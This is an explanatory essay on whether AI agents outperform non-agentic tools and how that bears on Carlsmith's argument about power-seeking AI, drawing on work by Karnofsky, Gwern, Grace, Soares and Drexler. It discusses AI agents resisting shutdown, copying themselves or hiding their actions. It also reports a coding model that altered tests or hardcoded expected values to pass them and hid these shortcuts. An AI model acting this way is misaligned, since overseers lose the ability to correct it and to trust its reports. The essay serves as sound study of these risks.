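# Whether AI Agents Will Be More Useful than Non-Agentic AI, and What That Means for the Risk of Misalignment

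## What agents are, and where their usefulness enters the argument about risk

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as translation programs and weather models, take an input, return an output and stop. Others work towards a goal over many steps. One of these systems, asked to fix a software bug, reads the code, makes a change, runs the tests, and tries another change if they fail. Researchers and companies call these systems agents. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and a chair of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, described the rise of agents as the most consequential shift of the past year, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*. He said that with a chatbot "the human is in the loop", whereas an agent can work on a problem for hours or days.

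The distinction matters for one argument that advanced AI could end in catastrophe. The argument is that very capable agents might take control away from people, and that companies and governments will build such agents anyway because nothing else will do the work as well. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gave the argument its best-known form. Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, was writing about existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He gave several reasons for expecting people to build dangerous agents, and put most weight on the usefulness of agents. He wrote that it would be "a substantial source of comfort" if agents turned out not to be uniquely useful.

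### Planning, awareness and capability

Carlsmith describes what agents do as agentic planning, which means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world. The model has to link actions to their results so that the system can compare possible actions and pick those whose results score well by some standard. One of his examples is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The traveller knows roughly which flights exist and how long the drive to the airport takes, compares a few options by price and arrival time, then buys a ticket and sets an alarm.

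The definition is broad. The system need not contain a formula that states its objective, keep the same objective over time, or look far ahead. It may have no objective until someone gives it a task. It also doesn't need a robot body, since a program that can only answer questions could still choose its answers by planning. Its inner workings need only match the description closely enough for the description to be useful in predicting what the system does.

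AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat leading human players at the board game Go, qualifies as an agent because it looks ahead through sequences of moves and chooses among them in order to win. Carlsmith also counts various self-driving cars. A thermostat doesn't qualify, because it switches the heating on below a certain temperature without any model of what heating does. A forest fire doesn't qualify either, even though it spreads reliably. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the computer game StarCraft, is a doubtful case. It uses flexible strategies that unfold over a whole match, but Carlsmith thought it an open question whether the program represents the distant consequences of its moves.

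Writing out a plan is different from planning. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It may supply a decent business plan when asked for an excellent one. But Carlsmith explained in a February 2025 essay that the model does not choose its words by working out what effects they will have and which effects it prefers. A programmer can nonetheless build an agent around the same model. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a user states an objective in ordinary language, the model draws up a plan, and the surrounding software carries out the plan and revises it as results come in.

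A non-agentic system returns an output, such as a prediction or a translation, without choosing it to bring about an outcome. Tool AI computes and presents information while people decide and act, but it can still be agentic. For example, if a Go teacher asks AlphaGo for the best move and then decides which move to play, AlphaGo serves as a tool even though it finds the move by planning.

Software companies define agents differently. Anthropic's developer guide, *Building effective agents*, reserves the word "agent" for systems in which a language model directs its own steps and use of software tools. It calls a system a workflow if a programmer fixed the order of the steps in advance. This definition depends on who controls the sequence, regardless of whether the system has objectives or a model of the world, though in practice it overlaps heavily with definitions that require them. Carlsmith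 judged in 2025 that existing AI agents already plan, act on their plans, follow them through and aim at outcomes, "at least in weak forms". He found it harder to tell whether they plan far enough ahead for seizing power to be useful to them, or whether they ever consider doing so.

Planning alone does not make a system dangerous. AlphaGo models only the Go board, so its plans can't involve its own off switch. Carlsmith therefore adds another property, strategic awareness. A planner has this property if it plans using a model of the world good enough to represent the effects of gaining or losing power. Such a system could answer, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. As far as Carlsmith could tell, self-driving cars can't do this; they combine a route map with short-range predictions about traffic. A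 language model might have learned the answers but still lack strategic awareness if it doesn't use them to make plans.

The remaining property, advanced capability, means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that confer real power in today's world. Carlsmith lists scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. He includes this condition because an incompetent system that seeks power poses little threat. He calls a system with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness an APS system.

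### Why a planner might seek power

Carlsmith uses "power" to mean whatever helps agents with many different objectives achieve them, such as money, computing power, infrastructure or influence over people. Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep resources, influence or freedom from control. The case for expecting a planner to seek power assumes very little about its goal. As Tarsney puts it, after the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The goal of fetching coffee alone gives a machine a reason to stop its owner from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. Much the same reasoning applies to acquiring resources and to stopping anyone from replacing the goal. Philosophers call this pattern instrumental convergence, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones.

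Carlsmith cites a small demonstration in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players at hide-and-seek, rewarding the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them. Neither team was rewarded for using the blocks and ramps around them. The hiders learned to wall themselves in with blocks, the seekers learned to get in with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramp away before the seekers could reach it. It is unclear how much planning the players did, and their trainers had no wish to discourage the behaviour. Still, the players learned to control resources even though their rewards had nothing directly to do with resources.

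Whether any of this does harm depends on the objectives behind it. Misalignment is unintended behaviour that comes from a system's objectives rather than from a lack of skill. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price is not misaligned, since it was aiming at what its designers wanted. Misaligned behaviour is more like an employee stealing from the company than one giving a bad presentation. It need not involve seeking power. Carlsmith imagines a system in charge of an electrical grid whose faulty objectives lead it, in certain storms, to supply town A and leave town B without electricity. People in town B may suffer badly, but the system does nothing to stop engineers from correcting it.

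An agent that resisted correction would differ from an ordinary malfunction because it would adapt to whatever people did to stop it. Contamination from a nuclear meltdown spreads and is hard to clean up, but it doesn't adapt to the cleanup. A power-seeking agent might hide what it was doing, copy itself or get more computing power, because each of these would help it achieve its objective. This is why Carlsmith regards power-seeking as the most likely route from unintended AI behaviour to existential catastrophe. People have a much better chance of noticing and containing other kinds of damage before they become catastrophic.

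Researchers dispute how far this reasoning goes. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that agents may not pursue everything that would help them. Money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. An agent might also seek some power without going as far as disempowering humanity to get it. Mathematical results have not shown that agents would go that far. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a simple model of decision-making, most ways of assigning rewards favour avoiding shutdown, essentially because shutdown is one state among many. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that such a count ignores designers' judgement and any moral understanding the agent has. Someone who meets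 an old lady could help, insult, mug or murder her, but the number of bad options is no reason to expect that person to choose one.

Tarsney takes a middle position. He shows that power, on several definitions, is useful to an agent whose goals are unknown, but also that in many situations nobody can rank the agent's options by power without knowing those goals. The prediction that an agent will seek power is firmer when it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Carlsmith conceded in 2025 that his earlier version of the idea was too loose. On his revised account, an agent will seek power only if it cares about outcomes over a period long enough for power to help achieve them, and prefers the gamble to carrying on as normal. He compares such an agent to an employee who could hack her company's payment system for $10 million, with even odds of success and a life on the run afterwards.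 Her choice depends on how much she likes her job, how much she wants the money, how she feels about lying and stealing, and how much she dreads failure.

So a planner with almost any goal may have some reason to seek power, but that reason may well not be strong enough to make it do so. That dispute is about how agents will behave once they exist, and it doesn't address why anyone would build them.

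### What customers would pay for

Customers value agents for their ability to plan, not for power-seeking, which people fear as a side effect. A firm that buys a coding agent pays for working code and gains nothing if the agent copies itself to another server. In Carlsmith's analogy, if people pay well for tables and the cheapest way to make them is out of flammable wood, then manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables, even though buyers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones.

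The comparison fits less well when gaining influence is part of the job, as it is in business, political and military strategy. A political campaign's adviser needs to foresee what an endorsement would lead to, so a buyer of AI for this kind of work has a reason to want strategic awareness as well as planning. A system that gains influence for its client in the ways the client intended is seeking power without being misaligned. The worry is that the same skills would also serve an objective nobody intended.

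### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument has six premises, all about the period up to 2070. He assigns each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The premises, with Thorstad's short labels, are as follows.

1. Possibility: people become able to build APS systems at a cost they can afford.
2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build APS systems and put them to use.
3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to use anyway.
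4. Power-seeking: some of the systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, with large effects. Carlsmith suggests more than $1 trillion of damage in total.
5. Disempowerment: this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe.

Usefulness enters the argument with Incentives, which requires APS systems to do valuable work that systems without all three properties could not do about as well and as cheaply. A system like AlphaGo that planned delivery routes would be an agent, and perhaps a very profitable one, but it would add nothing to the case for building APS systems, because its model of the world would contain only roads and parcels. Carlsmith himself thinks people can probably get a lot of useful intellectual work out of AI that lacks at least one of the dangerous features, such as AI whose goals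 extend only to the near future.

If APS systems are less useful than non-agentic ones, people have less reason to build them, and the premises from Alignment difficulty onwards lose much of their subject matter. But Carlsmith counts two further pressures towards agents under Incentives. Agents might be the cheapest systems to build with the available techniques, or they might emerge in very sophisticated systems without anyone intending it. Thorstad mentions a separate objection to the Incentives premise, that for financial or political reasons, nobody able to build such systems will have strong incentives to do so.

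### Four questions for each kind of work

Forecasting a storm and running a company have too little in common for one verdict on usefulness to cover both. For any particular kind of work, it helps to ask:

1. What does a non-agentic system achieve?
2. What does an agent add?
3. Does the work need strategic awareness, or only planning?
4. If there is a substitute for the agent, is it still non-agentic once its parts are joined?

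We need evidence to know what each kind of system can achieve, because guesses about what a job requires can be badly wrong. Carlsmith observes that self-driving cars manage with little broad understanding of what is going on, although driving seems to require it. The need for strategic awareness depends partly on how long the work lasts. An agent helping a company grow over five years could benefit from gaining extra computing power, but an agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to.

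A substitute is a non-agentic system, or an arrangement of such systems and people, that does an agent's job about as well and at about the same cost. Carlsmith sketches an arrangement that could take over a chief executive's long-term planning. One system predicts how a plan would affect the company's earnings, and another generates plans with high predicted earnings. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would call a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth splits the plan into tasks for other systems. No single system needs to pursue the company's earnings, but the combined system does, and it is an agent with strategic awareness.

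Giving some of the steps to people might change that, and Carlsmith does not count a system as an AI agent if people make up a significant part of it. The effect depends largely on what those people do. If a manager approves every plan the machines produce, the system behaves much as it would without the manager.

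## Why agents were expected to displace tools

The hope of getting the benefits of advanced AI without building agents is older than today's language models. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised it in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a small research organisation. The institute hoped to design a "Friendly" AI, an agent whose goals would be good for people. In a passage that a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he complained that the institute assumed any very advanced AI would have to be an agent.

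Karnofsky's model for a tool was Google Maps, which compares possible routes, scores them by things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky thought a tool and an agent could share almost all of their workings. Both calculate which action would do best on some measure, given a fixed body of data. The tool then shows people that action and its likely effects, while the agent carries it out. A programmer who can separate the calculating from the acting can replace the acting with a report, and Karnofsky believed that nearly all existing software allowed this. For example, IBM's Watson spoke its answers aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have listed its best guesses with a score beside each.

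Karnofsky therefore expected advanced AI to be a tool by default. He thought a tool would be extremely useful, and much safer than an agent because it would have no reason to mislead the people who read its output. Some people objected that a tool would need to collect data, which is already a kind of action. He answered that it could recommend collecting more data and leave the decision to people, who could gradually stop reviewing such requests once the process had proved reliable. Others said that rival teams would build agents anyway, to gain power quickly. He replied that the remedy for reckless builders was security, since they would be unlikely to apply a theory of Friendliness. Security may be the right remedy, but somebody still has a reason to build agents if they bring power faster than tools do.

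Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied the same year, mostly about safety. He thought the phrase "just display the plan" hid the hard parts. A planner facing a large problem can't score every possible action, so it has to search selectively, and what it finds depends on how it searches as well as on what the user wanted. He pointed out that anyone can count the moves in a given Rubik's Cube solution, yet it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves every position in 20. Explaining the plan can be as hard as finding it. If a chess program recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of move sequences. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, doctors may have to trust the proposal without being able to check it, and their approval then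 adds little protection. Yudkowsky allowed that tool AI might turn out to be the best design, but denied that this was obvious.

On usefulness, he argued that Karnofsky was thinking of the software people notice, while most code acts without asking anyone. A computer reallocates its memory and a car adjusts its fuel mixture without first suggesting it to the user, and factory robots do the work themselves instead of giving a worker instructions. Programmers leave people out wherever human advice isn't worth getting. These examples are good evidence that people want automation but weaker evidence that they want agents, because a fuel controller doesn't plan anything.

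### Results instead of advice

The fullest case that agents would displace tools was *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the independent writer Gwern Branwen. It makes an economic claim about what customers want and a technical claim about how machines become intelligent. A reader can accept either claim without the other.

The economic claim is that people want results, and advice is a poor substitute. Someone who opens Google Maps wants to reach the destination, preferably without driving. An investor wants money, and has little use for a stock tip that expires in a few microseconds. In Gwern's words, "autonomous agent AIs are what we and the free market want". A tool leaves the rest of the job to a person, which slows it down.

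Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, limits how much a faster machine can speed up a decision that also involves people. If people account for a fraction *h* of the time a decision takes, even an infinitely fast machine can speed up the whole process by a factor of at most 1/*h*. For example, if a human supervisor causes half of the delay in a trading system, an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed. As the machine gets faster, the supervisor causes a larger share of the remaining delay, and the firm gains more by removing that person. It may do so even if the machine is worse at parts of the supervisor's job.

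Gwern's best illustration is "advanced chess", in which a person and a chess program play as a team. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. By the early 2000s the programs chose most moves, but their human partners, often not grandmasters, still helped a good deal by picking among the programs' suggestions. From about 2007, by Gwern's account, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes a slip of the mouse. The human's role has since shrunk mostly to preparing opening moves.

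Chess is a favourable case for this argument because the rules never change and nobody disputes who won. By contrast, a doctor who approves a treatment plan may know what the patient would refuse, and is legally responsible if the plan goes wrong. Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual local circumstances and fear of rare disasters can slow the adoption of agents, but he doesn't expect the pressure to adopt them to go away.

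His example from YouTube comes closer to a direct comparison. The site had recommended videos by predicting what a viewer would watch next. Its engineers replaced that system with one based on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, in which behaviour that earns reward becomes more likely. The new recommender took account of how a suggestion would affect what the viewer did afterwards. The lead author said in 2019 that this was "The largest single launch improvement in YouTube for two years", and that the system could lead viewers towards a different state, whereas the old one offered them more of what they already knew. By the company's own figures, then, replacing a predictor with something closer to an agent brought a gain. Such gains make some people uneasy because the improvement came partly from changing the viewers. But the recommender did not need strategic awareness,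 since it could do its job with a model of viewers and videos that included nothing about who could turn it off.

Gwern even disputes that Google Maps is a good example of a tool. When enough drivers follow its advice, they change the traffic, sometimes for the worse. Google also has a strong incentive to test variations on its users and keep whatever raises usage and advertising revenue. Gwern suggests that this arrangement is a "secret agent" with a hidden goal. That seems overstated, because Google's staff set up the experiments and decide what counts as success, and a system with people in such an important role is not an AI agent on Carlsmith's definition. Still, Karnofsky's example of one user weighing one route leaves out the effects of millions of people following the tool's advice.

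### Learning by choosing

Gwern also argues that a system that chooses its own data, computations and experiments will learn better than one that takes whatever it is given. This argument would hold even if nobody wanted AI to act in the world.

A toy problem shows why choosing its own data can help a program so much. A line runs from 0 to 1, with a hidden boundary somewhere on it. Points to the left of the boundary are labelled "no" and points to the right are labelled "yes". A program that receives labelled points at random needs roughly 1/*ε* of them to locate the boundary with an error of about *ε*. A program that picks its own points can request the label of the line's midpoint, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the boundary, and so on. Each label halves the remaining range, so this program needs only about log₂(1/*ε*) labels. For an error of 1%, that means about 7 labels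 instead of about 100. Real problems are rarely this simple, and the savings are usually smaller.

Gwern finds the same pattern at many levels. Neural networks do better when they can concentrate on the informative parts of an input, or spend longer on the hard cases. Automated searches can choose a network's settings and even its design. The benefit is clearest when a system can act on its surroundings. A large collection of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a program that only studied the collection couldn't learn to grip. A robot can learn to grip by trying movements, keeping those that nearly work and trying again. AlphaGo learned in both ways. It first reached a professional standard by learning to predict the moves in human games. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, which took it into positions that appeared in none of those games.

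He also offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions, so it can do anything a tool can do, and it can do more where acting helps. The best agent is therefore at least as good as the best tool, provided it has had enough data to learn when not to act. But this proof leaves out price. Buyers compare the systems they can get for the same money, and Gwern himself says that the more active designs are harder to build and may take much more computation to train.

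Much of what Gwern counts as agency falls well short of what Carlsmith calls agentic planning. An image classifier might choose to train on more photographs of cats, but it isn't pursuing anything in the world, and a model of how power works would be useless to it. If Gwern is right about learning, developers have a strong reason to build systems that make choices, but not necessarily systems with strategic awareness.

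Replying to Gwern in 2023, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard University, agreed that agents are useful and that people will build them, but disagreed about where their intelligence comes from. He compared a model like GPT-3.5, which powered the early ChatGPT, to a forklift with a light adapter bolted on. The forklift is a network trained to predict the next piece of text in a huge, fixed collection, a stage that he estimated took 99.9% of the computation. The adapter is the small amount of further training and prompting that turns the predictor into a chatbot or an agent. Barak argued that training on this scale takes trillions of small adjustments, and that no system could make that many if it had to act in the world and wait for a reward each time.

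Developers today train their models in roughly the order Barak described. They start with prediction on an enormous body of text, then apply reinforcement learning, using both tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and programming problems, and people's ratings of the model's answers. General ability came from the predictors, whereas a strong reading of Gwern's claim implies that it should have come from agents exploring on their own from the beginning. Gwern's essay is still consistent with this outcome, since he calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch and recommends it for learning to control things.

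But a training stage's share of the computation is a poor measure of what it contributes. Developers have put far more computation into reinforcement learning since 2023, and even a modest amount can change what a model can do. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone, applied to a model already trained by prediction, raised its score on a demanding American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. The model had presumably learned most of the mathematics from prediction. Through trial and error, it learned to work through problems at length and check its own steps. It was still only answering mathematics problems, though, so the result doesn't show a gain from acting in the world.

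Barak's picture supports tools less than some might have hoped. If most of an agent's ability sits in the predictor, then a company with a good predictor has already paid for most of an agent. Turning the predictor into an agent is a short and fairly cheap step, so even a modest advantage in usefulness could persuade the company to take it.

### Carlsmith's three reasons for expecting planners

Carlsmith quotes Gwern's economic argument in a footnote, but his own case rests on available techniques and unintended planning as well as on usefulness.

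Carlsmith argues that the work people want from AI probably contains many "strategically-aware agentic planning shaped holes". Launching a product, running a programme of experiments and winning an election all require someone to bring about a particular result in a complicated and unfamiliar setting, with few chances to practise. A system that can work out the consequences of its actions beforehand has an advantage in such work. Strategic awareness helps because the work involves other people, and because the system needs to recognise which options are open to it. Carlsmith adds that planning may be useful even to a system that only answers questions, since a good forecaster has to decide what data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow. This is close to Gwern's point about learning.

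The available techniques might lead developers to build agents even if customers don't value planning. Most useful tasks may come with too few examples to train a specialised system for each, so a developer might do better with one system that understands the world broadly and learns new tasks quickly. Carlsmith could imagine that the best way to build one would be to train planners among other agents in simulated environments, then adapt them to particular jobs. Developers have since done something closer to the reverse, training systems to predict text, which gives them broad understanding, and only later to pursue goals. Carlsmith's observation that training on internet text is a bad way to limit what a system understands about its own strategic situation has held up better. A company that wants a model to handle invoices will usually start from one that was also trained on a great deal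 of text about computing power, corporate politics and AI systems that people switch off.

Planning might also arise as a by-product of training. If planning helps a system predict text, training it very hard on prediction might produce planning inside it, and the developer might not be able to tell. Gwern considered this kind of worry mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, an early large language model, could play the part of an agent after training only on prediction. A model that can write a convincing schemer must represent something about how schemers choose their next move, although playing a part is not the same as having a goal. Carlsmith also mentions that separate systems might behave like an agent once they interact, even if no designer intended it.

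*Tools want to become agents* describes a stranger route, in which a tool searches for the best way to achieve a goal with its owner's resources. The tool is one of those resources, possibly the most powerful, so for many goals the best plan it could find would be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan could do this implicitly, by leading the owner to consult the tool constantly and do whatever it recommends. Google Maps can't produce a plan like this, because it chooses only among roads. The argument applies to a tool that can represent itself as having effects on the world and whose owner asks it for open-ended plans, and such a tool already has most of what makes an APS system worrying.

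Given the weight Carlsmith puts on usefulness, he would have reason to be comforted, as he remarks, if APS systems turned out not to be uniquely useful. The by-product worry would shrink as well, because training would be less likely to produce planning in a system that gained little from it. But the argument from available techniques would still give him reason to worry, since planners could be the cheapest systems to make, like the flammable tables in his analogy.

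He also gives several reasons to doubt that planners will dominate. Translation, protein classification and predicting how people will respond don't seem to need planning or strategic awareness, at least at the level AI had reached when he wrote, and perhaps most valuable work is similar. A system that does one specialised job can manage with a limited understanding of the wider world, as a factory worker often can. Some buyers may avoid planners because they fear the risks, and others because they worry that a system that plans and understands its own situation would deserve moral consideration.

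Carlsmith's most important caution is against assuming that an AI system will need an ability for a task because humans use that ability to do it. His impression is that the record of such claims is "quite poor". People plan because evolution shaped their minds under constraints that AI developers don't share. Behavior can also look planned when it isn't, as when a squirrel buries nuts without anticipating winter. Writing complex code once seemed to require high-level planning, but language models began to write it even though nobody could say whether they planned at all.

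This caution is a strong objection to the claim that a job *requires* a planner, but a weaker one to the claim that a planner would do the job better, or more cheaply, than the best non-agentic system. Comparing the two products on the same work would settle the second claim.

### How single-minded a buyer wants an agent to be

Buyers might want agents without wanting the relentless kind found in arguments about catastrophe. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, considered this possibility in a January 2019 post, *Will humans build goal-directed agents?* He accepted that people have goals and want AI to help achieve them, but pointed out that this only implies that the person and the AI system together will be goal-directed. For example, a manager could decide each morning what a system should do that day, and the system could plan only as far as the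 evening. Together they would pursue a long-term goal, though the system alone would not. Shah didn't present this as a safe design, since a very capable system could do a lot of damage in a day.

Shah found it more convincing to argue that goal-directed systems can find solutions nobody has thought of, as AlphaGo did with some of its moves. Goal-directedness was one of the few known ways to exceed human performance, but he still wanted researchers to look for others. *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2019) considers what safety research might look like if AI systems need not pursue goals. Shah regarded a system as clearly goal-directed if it maximises a fixed, known objective, and as not goal-directed if it maximises no simple objective. He placed in between a system that is uncertain about its objective and learns about it from people, because its actions serve someone else's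 goal.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, bases an economic objection on this middle ground. She argues that people use "goal-directed" for different things. The frightening version is a utility maximiser, which always takes the action with the best expected result on one fixed measure. Such a machine has a use for nearly every resource it could get. But a system can tend to bring about some result without taking every opportunity to do so. Grace calls such systems pseudo-agents, and weak pseudo-agents if they neither look for new ways to reach the result nor try to make themselves more consistent.

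Her example is a household robot made of an enormous number of reflexes. If it is in the hallway, it moves north. If it is in the kitchen with its hands by its legs, it raises them to its waist. With enough well-chosen rules, the robot could tidy a house reliably, and nothing in it would push it to become a more single-minded tidier. Carlsmith wouldn't call this robot an agent, since it has no model of what tidying leads to, though its owner might never notice the difference.

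Grace grants that buyers want some goal-directedness, because they want to hand over an objective and have the system work out the strategy. But if single-minded pursuit of a slightly wrong objective tends to end in disaster, it should also produce plenty of smaller unwelcome surprises along the way, which cost the buyer money. She notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. She therefore expects the market to settle on systems that achieve much of what users want without too many side effects. She concedes that these systems would probably still have more agency than is good for society, since some of the harm would fall on people other than the buyer.

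In one of her scenarios, most of the demand was for systems like GPT or the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. The market has since moved towards agents faster than that scenario suggested. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI predicting in January 2025 that agents might "join the workforce" that year, and notes that Microsoft devoted its 2025 developer conference to the "age of AI agents". These examples show that sellers were betting on agents, but not that the agents did better work or that buyers wanted anything like a utility maximiser.

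A case on the same page tests Grace's argument more directly. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which many programmers used as a coding agent, sometimes passed tests by returning the expected values or altering the tests instead of fixing the program. Users reported that it also hid these shortcuts in other files. Grace had this kind of unwelcome surprise in mind, and it gave Anthropic a commercial reason to train the next model differently. But Anthropic had noticed some of the cheating before release, described it in the document it published with the model, and released the model anyway. Customers used it despite the problem. Buyers' dislike of side effects does restrain developers, but only until the product is useful enough to make up for them.

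### Long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), thinks that weak goal pursuit won't be enough for the most valuable work. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares (2023) uses "wanting" in what he calls a behaviourist sense. An AI system wants an outcome in this sense if it brings the outcome about from many different starting points and despite many different obstacles, whether or not it has feelings. In an example he borrows from Yudkowsky, nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

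A large and novel engineering project runs into one surprise after another, and a system can finish it only by finding its way back towards the same target each time. This is what Soares means by wanting, and he concludes that skill at long tasks and wanting-like behaviour are nearly the same thing. This implies that Grace's household robot will do well in a familiar house and badly at anything long and unpredictable. Grace would agree, since she says the robot shouldn't be expected to find new routes to its goal. They disagree about how much valuable work is like tidying a familiar house.

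Soares has also argued that a tool can't avoid the problem by producing a complete plan at the start. Even in chess, no program can list all its moves before the game begins, because the right move depends on what the opponent does, so someone has to run the program again after every reply. Planning scientific research in advance is much harder, since a full plan would have to cover every possible result of every experiment, along with the new ideas each result might prompt. A person using a tool on a long project must therefore keep going back to it, and one who follows every recommendation, like the manager who approves every plan, contributes little and slows the work down.

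This would tie the usefulness of agents closely to their danger. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the post critically, still thought it had caught something important. Language models didn't try very hard to achieve long-term goals on their own, which was good news to people worried about AI but a defect to investors who wanted an AI that could found and run a company. Companies were working to fix it.

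Soares also claims, with less argument, that an AI system may pursue a different target from the one its developers trained it on. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but humans ended up wanting good meals and friends who admire them, and later invented birth control. An AI system with an unintended target might treat shutdown as one more obstacle. Byrnes replied that a system could also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to hold back. Thorstad makes a similar point with his example of robbing a bank.

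Soares describes his main claim as almost a tautology, which makes it hard to say what would count against it. If completing a long task is enough to show wanting, then no completed task can be a counterexample. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, pointed out that a system might be very good at answering "Which action would produce the most X?" and just as good when the question is about Y. Such a system is skilled at finding means to ends, but whoever is asking chooses the ends and can change them with a new prompt. The argument for catastrophe requires a system with a goal that persists when its users want something else.

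A fairer test would be whether an AI system could carry out months of surprising and difficult work, getting round every obstacle in the task, and still drop the goal without resistance as soon as its user changed the instructions. Soares could still say that such a system wanted the goal while it was working, but it would show that a system can be skilled at long tasks without the sort of wanting that matters for risk. Another test would compare training methods. People could review a system's actions hour by hour over a six-month project, rewarding each action for how sensible it looked and never rewarding the final outcome. If systems trained this way performed as well as systems trained on results, long-term wants would look unnecessary. If they performed far worse, developers would be under pressure to train on results, and Soares's view would gain support.

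In December 2023, Alexander Turner, who had helped prove the theorems about shutdown, tried to turn the dispute into a prediction. He gave a 70% chance that within two years AI would write novels that readers judged at least as good as a typical bookshop novel. If that happened, he was 85% confident that a system as tool-like as GPT-4 could write such novels. Critics replied that "tool-like" was itself in dispute and that nobody knew how to measure it.

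*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) describes simple tests meant to capture abilities expected to underlie success on long tasks, such as persistence and adaptability. It reports that agents' scores on one adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with their scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. Three other tests had correlations above 0.8. This fits what Soares would predict, but more capable models tend to score higher on most tests, whatever the tests measure. The correlation also can't show whether an agent that keeps going when a bug is hard to fix would keep going when its user told it to stop.

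## Drexler's proposal to build general capability from separate services

Soares had in mind a single system that completes a long project. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thought that many separate systems could do such work together. He called this model Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a 200-page report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

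A service performs a bounded task with bounded time and resources. A translation service might come to translate better than any person, which would require it to represent a great deal about history, engineering and slang, but it would still only translate text. In a 2019 *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex, the blogger Scott Alexander compared services to machines. One human body had to evolve to run, lift and fight, but engineers built the car, the crane and the gun separately, and each does its job better than the body can.

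A collection of services lacks general ability if some tasks fall outside all of them, so Drexler includes the service of developing new services. When someone asks for a new capability, development systems work out what it should do, design, train and test it, and improve it as users respond. "Comprehensive" then means that the services could together cover the same range of tasks as artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a system that can do nearly any intellectual task. Development services could also improve the algorithms and training methods used to make them, so AI could advance very quickly without any system rewriting itself.

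Agents are one product among others in this model. Drexler counts self-driving cars as agents, but points out that they don't learn individually. Their makers pool the experience of many vehicles, use it to train a better driving system centrally, and send that system out to the fleet. He also grants that general, intelligent agent services "are surely useful".

### What Drexler thought broad agents would not add

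Drexler's chapter "AGI agents offer no compelling value" is about a specific kind of agent, one that is opaque, modifies itself, and pursues open-ended goals in the world. People had argued that such an agent was inevitable, either because self-improving AI might turn into one by itself or because one might be too valuable not to build.

Drexler argues that a technology that lets an agent improve itself would work just as well in an ordinary laboratory, where developers could use it to improve AI and test each component. The technology would be able to improve AI before it could plan a seizure of power, so developers would already be using it for research by then. He adds that customers pay for specific results, such as a spacecraft design or a proof of a theorem, and no single service needs every skill. An agent that taught itself a new job would have to do all the work that development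 services do in the open, and doing it inside the agent would make it hidden but no easier.

He adds that developers who optimise a component hard for a bounded task will remove everything the task doesn't need. Such components, he writes, "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". The argument is convincing for a translation service, since computation costs money and thinking about power doesn't improve a translation. It is less convincing for business strategy, because customers are paying partly for an understanding of who holds power.

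Carlsmith notes that many of Drexler's arguments concern self-improving or unbounded agents, and his own argument requires neither property. A system that ran a product launch for six months on a fixed budget could be both a service in Drexler's sense and an APS system in Carlsmith's. Even if everything in Chapter 12 is right, companies could still have strong reasons to build planners, so the usefulness premise could still hold.

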